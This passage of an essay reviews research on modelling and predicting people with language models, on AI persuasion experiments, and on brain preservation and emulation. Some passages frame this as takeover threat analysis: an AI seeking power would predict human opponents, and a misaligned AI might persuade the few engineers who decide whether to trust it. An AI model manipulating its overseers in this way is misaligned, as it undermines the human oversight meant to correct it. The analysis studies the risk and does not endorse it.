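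Overall productivity is also a poor measure of what intelligence can do where people use it. Suppose AI did 5% of all the work in the economy instantly and for free. The other 95% would take as long as before, so output per hour would rise by

1 / 0.95 − 1 ≈ 5.3%.

That would happen only once, adding about one percentage point a year over five years. A superintelligence that did the same 5% of the work would add no more unless it did it better.

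Smith thinks AI could raise productivity a great deal even if it never becomes much cleverer than people, because it combines human-style intelligence with the abilities of a computer, including easy copying. AI might also learn skills that no one can write down. For example, the German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines so precisely that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how the company does it, but an AI that watched every worker through cameras and sensors might piece the knowledge together. AI might also find patterns in economies or turbulent air that are too complicated for a person to understand but reliable enough to use.

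Firms that rebuild their work around AI could help show which explanation is right. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, these firms should far outperform competitors in many industries. If returns to intelligence are low, they should outperform mainly in work such as programming, where a computer can check the answers.

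## How well people can be modelled and predicted

An AI that tried to take over would face human opponents, so it would help to know what they were about to do. Many people expect a system far smarter than us to model, predict and steer us, perhaps as easily as a parent guesses what a toddler will do next. That expectation combines three abilities:

- Predicting a crowd means forecasting totals and averages, such as how a country will vote.
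- Predicting a named individual means forecasting what this one person will answer or do.
- Influencing a choice means changing what someone decides, which may require very little prediction.

Researchers have tested all three with language models. None of these models copies how a brain works, so they are all behavioural models.

### Crowds

Crowds are easier to predict than individuals because people's quirks tend to cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 voters independently has a 60% chance of voting yes. The best guess about any one voter is wrong 40% of the time, but the share voting yes will be between 59% and 61% about 95% of the time. However, if a model makes the same error about everyone, the errors don't cancel out.

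*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and a language model then read the transcript and the person's survey answers and imitated that person. The team has since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The real and simulated people took part in the same five published experiments, including one on how a person's intentions affect how much others blame them. The simulations were good at ranking the effects by size, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but they typically made the effects about five times too large. Five experiments are too few to show that the simulations would rank effects as well in other experiments.

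In a larger test, simulated crowds did worse. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used digital twins, which are language models that have each read one person's answers to over 500 questions and then answer new ones as that person would. Across 19 new studies, they compared the twins with 1,784 real people on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. The twins' average differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. A random poll of n people typically misses by 1/√n standard deviations, so a poll with the same error would need only about

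1 / 0.352² ≈ 8 people.

The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Some errors arise because the model's answers are better informed or better reasoned than people's. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the project that collected the answers behind these twins, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. The project also showed people a high or low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's guesses shifted towards that number, while 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54.

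To predict minds with bounded rationality, a model has to learn which mistakes people make and when, so a cleverer model isn't automatically better at it. Park and colleagues found that richer information about each person reduced seven of eight known distortions in simulated answers, but not the tendency to act too rationally in games played for money. A superintelligence might learn people's mistakes much better than current models do, since many follow regular patterns.

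### People don't repeat their own answers

We shouldn't expect a model to predict every answer, because people contradict themselves. When Park and colleagues asked participants the same survey questions two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have misread a question or never had a firm opinion. Researchers often treat people's consistency with their own earlier answers, called test-retest reliability, as the upper limit on a model's accuracy.

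They then divide the model's accuracy by the ceiling. Toubia and colleagues tested their 2,058 participants again on questions that the twins hadn't seen. The people's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.72%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. The twins scored 71.72%, so their normalised accuracy is

71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 88%.

This sounds nearly perfect, but random guesses scored 59.17%, which normalises to 72%. A fairer measure is how far the twins got from random guessing towards people's own consistency:

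(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) ≈ 56%.

The ceiling isn't strict either. If a woman has an 80% chance of answering yes to some question on any given day, independently of her other answers, her answers on two different days will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so it predicts her better than her own earlier answer does. A normalised score could therefore exceed 100% without any error in the measurement.

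### One particular person

The first version of Park and colleagues' study, from 2024, became famous for a score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was also normalised, and that simulations which knew only demographic facts, such as a person's age and race, already reached about 70%. Park and colleagues' newer results on the same survey make these comparisons easier:

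| Method of prediction | Answers correct | Normalised by retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A smaller model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% | 95% |
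| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A model given someone's demographic facts did hardly better than one that gave everybody the same answer. The interview added nine points. Most of that gain remained after the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, when the score was still 67.1%. Even though the team had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, the interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

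The simulations also captured something about individuals. Those given the interview and survey answers matched the real person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. Those given only demographic facts matched the real person 61% of the time and the generic simulation 75% of the time.

Predicting what people did with money was harder. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations given only demographic facts. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The two-hour life-story interview and long questionnaire therefore did not improve predictions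 in these games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

Peng and colleagues' twins also gained little accuracy from personal information. They scored 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Personal information did more to improve the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers, which measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom. The correlation rose from 0.145 with only demographic facts to 0.197, which is still weak.

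Peng and colleagues explain how a model can get better at ranking people while its average error hardly changes. Suppose two demographically similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both and miss each by one point. A model with more information might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order.

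It isn't clear why personal information improved Park and colleagues' simulations so much more than Peng and colleagues'. A newer model doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. The subject matter may explain more. Many questions in the General Social Survey are about politics, religion and family, which people discuss at length in a life-story interview. Peng and colleagues' studies covered topics, such as luxury goods and online targeting, on which a person's earlier answers may have had little bearing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many predicted nearly the same scores for everyone. It concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured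 an individual.

### Choices in the laboratory

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The team built it by further training Llama, an open language model from Meta, with a dataset of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments included gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error which option pays best. The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest.

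Their measure is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments 0.56. Lower is better. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of

e^(−0.44) ≈ 64%, e^(−0.58) ≈ 56% and e^(−0.56) ≈ 57%.

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did well on earlier studies that were left out of its training, including one that changed the spaceships in a familiar task's story to magic carpets and another that added a third option to a two-option task. Its performance is impressive for a single model that covers so many tasks, but a lot of uncertainty remains about each choice. Centaur is also given the participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, which are far more relevant than any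 information an AI would usually have about a stranger.

Newer models learn from a wider range of behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists several, including Socrates, which learned from large social science surveys, and HumanLLM, which learned from social media. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur and Socrates with OSim-8B, which learned from conversations and role-play. A model that predicts choices well in the laboratory may not predict particular people well. When Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT.

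### How a life turns out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested whether anyone could predict how people's lives would go over several years, rather than their survey answers or immediate choices in a laboratory. Researchers had followed American children from birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables about 4,242 families by the time the children were nine. They invited other researchers to use these records to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Many of the 160 teams that took part used modern machine learning.

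The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by

1 − √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 11%,

and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. A simple statistical model with just four variables, chosen by an expert, did almost as well as the best entries.

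Something other than the algorithms must therefore have limited the predictions. To find out what, some of the same researchers interviewed 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports the results and divides prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a few thousand families are too few to reveal the best rule for making predictions. Irreducible error would remain even with the best rule, because the records leave out things that matter, including everything that happens after the last interview. If a girl's grades recover because a new teacher takes an interest in her at thirteen, nothing recorded at nine would have predicted it. The researchers conclude that people should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

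A superintelligence might overcome part of this limit. It could learn from hundreds of millions of lives, and the "irreducible" error is irreducible only with a particular set of records. An AI that read a family's messages every day would know about the new teacher within a week. But it would be making short forecasts and constantly updating them. To predict the girl's grades six years ahead, it would also have to predict the teacher, the school's hiring and everything else that affected her grades. Chaos and missing data would limit each of those forecasts.

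### Aaronson's argument about the brain

All these studies predict people from the outside. Scanning a person's brain and running a copy of it ahead of time might work better, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explains why a fully detailed copy might be impossible. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring such a state generally disturbs it. So a scanner that left the person unharmed could not record everything about their brain.

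People can copy the contents of a laptop because engineers design computers so that their ones and zeros survive small disturbances. A copy can ignore physical details below the level of those ones and zeros. Aaronson asks whether the brain has a similar level. Neurons fire when channels in their membranes open, and chance events among molecules affect when a channel opens. If one channel sometimes makes a neuron fire, and one neuron sometimes changes a decision, a copy that ignored the molecules would eventually choose differently from the original.

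Ordinary randomness isn't enough for Aaronson's purpose, because a predictor could still calculate the odds. For example, physicists can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they know the exact probability that it will decay within an hour. He therefore considers the more speculative possibility that some influences on people's decisions go back to quantum states from the early universe to which nobody could assign a probability. He regards this as an open question that physics and biology might one day answer.

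A common reply is that prediction doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In a class he taught at Berkeley, Aaronson himself wrote a simple program that guessed whether a student would press the F key or the D key next. It was right about 70% of the time, because most people are bad at typing at random. An AI that guessed its opponents' next moves that reliably would have a large advantage, regardless of what happens among the molecules in their brains. Aaronson's argument counts only against the strongest form of the modelling claim, that a machine could foresee everything a person will do. It matters more for revival, where the main issue is how much detail a copy needs.

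### Steering people

The most striking evidence of AI's power over people comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

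The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for this charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

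AI seems to have won by writing much more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. After practising against the AI and studying its answers, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind, but this gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Persuaders who made more factual claims per conversation changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

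This explanation matters because many people fear that an AI will persuade them by knowing them better than they know themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was talking to strangers, and Argyle (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a political message to its reader makes it much more persuasive than a single generic message. Persuading people may therefore have little to do with predicting them. A future AI might gain more from personal knowledge than current ones do, but today's persuasion results are not evidence that AI has a deep model of each listener.

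When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of a conversation with AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Influence is much weaker when people haven't agreed to a debate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It shifted support for the policy by about one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points. The paper argues that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because ordinary users can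 leave such a conversation or never start it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects in studies haven't shown up in the real world.

An AI can have more influence when people ask for its help with a decision. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had a significantly smaller effect.

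A misaligned AI might need to convince only the few engineers and managers who decide whether to trust it, and they would already be talking to it and asking for its advice. So the small effect of covert persuasion on ordinary users is not very reassuring about the risk of a takeover. But those engineers and managers would have more reason to be suspicious than a survey participant, and no experiment has measured how well they would resist.

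### Prediction without a copy

An AI that predicted people's answers to every survey as consistently as they repeat them might still not contain anything like those people. In Park and colleagues' study, a set of decision trees predicted 72.6% of the survey answers, almost exactly as many as Claude did with the interview and survey answers. A decision tree is a list of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether someone attends church every week and voted in the last election, so a few hundred of them would not amount to a copy of a person.

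*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, a system that uses a language model to write short programs, each a theory of how people choose in some task. These programs predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, or better. A short program and Centaur's network of 70 billion adjustable numbers can't both work the way a brain does, so we can't tell from accurate predictions alone which of them, if either, resembles human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for thinking and could learn to predict almost any data with some regularity, including data that didn't come from people.

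*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found that the way people work through a task reliably distinguishes them from current AI agents, even when both perform equally well. Training an AI on how people work may reduce this difference, but the AI would then be imitating one more kind of behaviour.

Questionnaires are also an easier test than a family would set for a revived relative. *Identity from the Outside* notes that Park and colleagues' original score measures only whether a simulation's answers match the person's recorded ones. It doesn't show whether the simulation could convince the person's friends in conversation, let alone whether it would still seem like the same person years later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) adds that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every digital twin loses something.

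## Reviving people from preserved or scanned brains

A brain holds a person's memories, unlike the decision trees that predicted people's survey answers, so the case for revival is strongest for people whose brains, or detailed scans of them, still exist. The argument is roughly that long-term memory and character depend on lasting physical structures, which remain after the heart stops and can then be preserved for a very long time with chemicals or extreme cold. On this view, if those structures are still there, bringing the person back is an engineering problem, and a superintelligence would be far better at engineering than people are.

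### When a person is lost for good

Doctors declare someone dead when they judge that nobody can restart the heart or the brain, a judgment that depends on the medicine of the time. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle prefers a criterion that doesn't change with technology. By his information-theoretic criterion, a person is dead only when the structures that encode memory and personality are too damaged to recover, even in principle. *Information-Theoretic Death* illustrates the difference with a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window onto concrete. It stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort someone could repair it with its memory intact.

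Cremation destroys the pattern. At the other extreme, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) point out in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* that some surgeons cool patients deeply and stop their hearts for 30 minutes. Their brains' electrical activity stops, yet these patients routinely recover full neurological function. So a person's memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. Nobody can yet say whether a person whose body has been frozen for forty years is dead by Merkle's criterion.

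### Merkle's three routes

Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, stores people in liquid nitrogen after their legal death in the hope of reviving them. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three ways to revive them. All three assume machines that can work on single molecules, and no such machines exist yet.

Repair in place keeps as much of the original tissue as possible. Robots about 2 micrometres wide would tunnel through the frozen blood vessels, which would bring them within about 20 micrometres of every point in the brain. They would warm the well-preserved regions and finish repairing them in liquid. Fractures and badly damaged regions would stay cold while the robots scanned and rebuilt them. The method works only if the robots can still recognise the blood vessels.

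Scan and restore suits worse damage. A scanner records the position and type of every atom, software repairs the damage in the digital copy, and a kind of 3D printer for atoms builds a healthy brain from the result. Because the digital copy doesn't decay, the software can take as long as it needs. Merkle imagines an array of tiny probes, each responsible for a square 100 nanometres wide. At a resolution of 0.1 nanometres the square contains a million points, and a probe that reads ten million points a second finishes it in a tenth of a second. If the array then moves one nanometre deeper, it gets through

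86,400 ÷ 0.1 = 864,000 nanometres a day,

or nearly a millimetre, so a brain 100 millimetres thick would take about four months. Covering a surface 100 millimetres square would take a trillion probes.

In scan to emulation, a computer runs an emulation of the scanned brain, so the person isn't physically rebuilt. Merkle thinks this could become possible before physical rebuilding does because it doesn't require a new body.

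According to Merkle, no method can do better than a full molecular scan, because it captures everything there is to know about the tissue. If such a scan isn't enough to restore someone, the information needed to do so is lost. That seems right unless, as Aaronson speculates, unmeasurable quantum states matter to who a person is.

Merkle also asks how anyone would know that a revival had worked. A revived man who says he doesn't feel like himself may be reporting a failure, or he may always have talked like that. Merkle would first record every nerve impulse in a terminally ill volunteer and build an emulation from the recordings. After the volunteer's death and preservation, researchers would build a second emulation from a scan and compare the two as data. He considers it wrong to switch on the second one while the method is still experimental, since it might be a new and damaged person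 who never agreed to the experiment. (Whether even a perfect copy would be the same person is a philosophical question that no such test can answer.)

### From a dead brain to a running model

An emulation, unlike a behavioural model, has to do what the original does through the same internal processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory in its own structure or report that it had none.

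Building an emulation takes five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals called aldehydes lock its proteins in place, and cold can then keep it stable.
2. Image it. The usual method is to cut the brain into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue up to twenty times its size with a polymer, so that a light microscope can see the connections.
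3. Trace the neurons. Software follows each one from image to image and marks its synapses, and people correct the errors. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
4. Assign properties to each neuron and connection, such as whether a synapse excites or inhibits and how strongly. Electron microscopes show little of this, so researchers have to work it out from molecular labels or from recordings of living animals.
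5. Run the model. It needs a real or virtual body, something to sense, and rules for changing its own connections so that it can learn.

Imaging and tracing have advanced fastest. The fourth step requires working out function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as an unsolved challenge. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

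### Flies, mice and people

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | All of it, in about ten animals | Reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | over 166,000 | All of it, in both sexes | Predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Run a whole cortex with wiring pieced together from many animals |
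| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run at full scale with mostly guessed wiring |

The largest complete wiring diagram by number of neurons appeared in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the diagram, which covers the male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, includes 125 million connections, and took Google, the Janelia research campus and others a decade to make. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

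A fly's brain wiring alone can reveal a surprising amount about how its brain works. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model from Berkeley with 140,000 very simple digital neurons, connected as in a real fly. When researchers stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, which fired at rates reasonably close to those in living flies.

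In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Its chief executive wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of the model's sensory neurons, and the Berkeley model computes how the rest respond. The program then reads the activity of a few of the thousand or more neurons that carry commands to a fly's body, and uses it to switch on controllers that engineers had already trained to walk like a fly. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

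*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the whole brain model were replaced by a simple script that told the body to groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar and otherwise walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them. By October, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) had reported behaviour from an untrained model that included the nerve cord, which is a fairer test of what wiring can do. But feeding and grooming are instincts that all flies share. Reviving a person would require recovering what that person had learned, and so far nobody has read a learned memory out of a preserved brain.

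The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2025, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The researchers drew on databases of cell types and connections from many mice, so the simulation isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

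The human simulation has the same weakness to an extreme degree. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. Each simulated neuron had about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

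Hardware is therefore less of an obstacle than the lack of data about a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest processors they list.

### Cost and time for a human brain

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. But the price may soon fall much further. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost of a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and thought it could take 17 years. Asimov Press now suggests about $100 million and five years, thanks to expansion microscopy, labels that give neurons different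 colours, and AI that corrects tracing errors. Scaling this up by the number of neurons gives

$100 million × (86 billion ÷ 70 million) ≈ $120 billion

for a human brain, and scaling it up by volume gives nearly $300 billion. These are rough figures, based on a mouse project that hasn't happened yet, and they cover only the wiring diagram.

Asimov Press expects the first human emulation "likely in the next few decades". Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) were less optimistic. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a whole brain emulation of a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. The survey predates much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and science, and AI already does much of the tracing. But AI can't replace the slow experiments that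 reveal how each type of neuron behaves, so a superintelligence might shorten this schedule by decades without making emulation immediate.

### Storing eight billion people

How much storage would it take to keep everyone? Suppose a brain has about 10^14 synapses and each needs 5 bits, enough to distinguish 32 strengths. One brain then takes

10^14 × 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes,

or roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Eight billion brains take about

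5 × 10^23 bytes,

or 500 zettabytes. All the storage devices in the world hold perhaps 20 zettabytes, though this is a very rough guess. Keeping everyone would then need about 25 times as much storage as exists now, which is a lot but doesn't sound impossible for a civilisation run by superintelligent machines.

The estimate leaves out the wiring, because five bits give the strength of a synapse but not which neuron it leads to. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 37 more bits, which raises the total to about 525 terabytes per person. A more efficient code could reduce this, since many connections are local, but a person probably has several times 10^14 synapses, which would increase it. The estimate also omits the shapes of neurons, the molecules at each synapse, the brain's other cells and its hormones.

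Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over 30 million times the 60 terabytes given above for the wiring diagram. The world's 20 zettabytes of storage would hold the images of seven to ten people, or about a thousand with the best compression they report, which shrinks files up to 128-fold. Merkle's molecular scan would need far more storage. He allows 200 bits for each water molecule, so the water in a single brain would take up about a million zettabytes before compression.

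Anyone who scanned the whole of humanity would therefore have to trace the neurons and throw most of the images away. They could not recover a discarded detail if they later learned that it mattered. A preserved brain is safer than a scan because a better scanner can examine it later. The memory bank in *AI 2027* holds scans, so its value for revival depends on how well its builders knew which details to keep.

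### What neuroscientists and doctors think

The neuroscientist survey went to people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. It drew 312 responses, 33 from the first group and 279 from the second, and about three-quarters of respondents finished it. Respondents estimated probabilities for a brain preserved with aldehydes and cold under ideal conditions. The median probability that it would retain enough information to decode "at least some long-term memories" was 41%. The median for an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-dependent behaviour was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal's brain cells before its death.

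Respondents disagreed deeply. Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% was not a typical opinion. The median was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. The response rates were only 12.1% and 7.3%, but the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain preservation had no special reason to reply.

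The team then surveyed 334 American doctors through a paid online panel in October 2025. The doctors imagined an elderly patient, preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose brain tests showed intact structure down to the synapses. They estimated the probability that "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality had survived, so that revival might be possible, even if only in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5%.

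The 25% figure is the chance that an ideally preserved brain keeps enough information. Revival would also require someone to develop the technology and use it on the patient. Asked more directly whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% of the doctors found this plausible and 47.0% implausible. The survey invitation mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted doctors with strong views, and few doctors study how memory works. One member of the survey team, Emil Kendziorra, belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation ("biostasis" is another word for cryonics).

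So experts don't regard the idea as absurd, but neither survey shows that it works, because both measure informed guesses about an experiment that nobody has done.

### Is the wiring enough?

In the survey, 70.5% of neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. Experiments on mice support this view. Researchers have tagged the neurons that were active when a memory formed, then made the mouse recall it by stimulating those neurons with light. Other researchers have erased memories or created false ones.

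Yet Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, say that seventy years of work have not produced conclusive evidence that it is. Memories might also depend on how easily each neuron fires, on chemical marks inside the cell or on the mesh of molecules around it. When mature neurons from the hippocampus are cooled, the tiny spines that carry many of their synapses disappear. The spines grow back in the same places when the neurons warm up, so something other than the spines must have stored their locations.

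Having a brain's wiring diagram may not lead quickly to an emulation. Scientists published the connectome of the roundworm, which has 300 neurons, in 1986, and the median neuroscientist doesn't expect an emulation of the worm until almost sixty years after that. The wiring diagram evidently leaves out a lot that matters for emulation.

This is a strong objection to reviving people from a wiring diagram alone, but a weaker one to preserving their brains. Good chemical preservation should also keep proteins, fats and genetic material roughly where they were, so a sufficiently fine scan could still find memories that depend on molecules. Preservation would fail completely only if memories existed purely as ongoing activity, and the recovery of patients after half an hour of electrical silence is good evidence against that. Still, 46.5% of the neuroscientists thought that reading a memory might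 require measurements of changing brain activity as well as a snapshot. Those measurements might come from other people, but if they had to come from the same person, anyone who died without a recording could not be revived.

### Brains in poor condition

Few real brains resemble the ones in the surveys. *Structural brain preservation* notes that scientists can't yet freeze and restore an organ as large as a heart or brain. Cryonics therefore relies entirely on future technology to undo the damage it causes. When blood stops flowing, brain cells begin to break down and clots form that keep out the preserving chemicals. In animal experiments, researchers start the procedure while the animal is deeply anaesthetised and its heart is still beating, but apparently no country allows this for people. Merkle admits that many of Alcor's patients have suffered extensive damage, and that there are serious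 questions about whether any technology could fully restore some patients' memories and personality.

Better practice could prevent some of this. About 71% of the surveyed doctors would allow a dying patient to take a blood thinner to improve preservation. If the patient had chosen an assisted death, 44.3% would let the procedure begin before the heart stops, and 28.8% were opposed. Cryonics done under good conditions can also avoid ice in the brain.

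Supporters also reply that damage doesn't necessarily destroy information, just as a torn page is still readable if all the pieces are there. Merkle expects software to reconstruct broken structures because healthy brain tissue contains a lot of redundancy. He also accepts that this has a limit. If several different healthy brains could have ended up with the same damage, there is no way to tell from the remains which one existed. A superintelligence could get much closer to this limit than people could, but it couldn't pass it.

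*Will Cryonics Work?* goes further and says that no technical argument against cryonics survives "even the briefest scrutiny". It cites a rabbit kidney that worked again after vitrification (cooling that turns tissue glassy instead of icy) and memories that survived the same treatment in simple animals. The second result is encouraging because it concerns a learned memory, but we can infer little from it about a human brain that spent hours without blood.

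This route is open to very few of the dead. Preservation organisations have several hundred patients, while about 170,000 people die every day. In *AI 2027*, a plague kills billions of people at about the same time. Robots get to their brains sooner than an undertaker would, but many would still wait much longer than the few minutes in the doctors' survey.

### Preservation as an alternative to haste

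Some people argue for building superintelligence as fast as possible because it might cure the diseases that kill over 60 million people a year. Bostrom has modelled a simple version of this bet. Suppose you can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with a safe one. If p is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it gives you a longer expected life as long as

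(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%.

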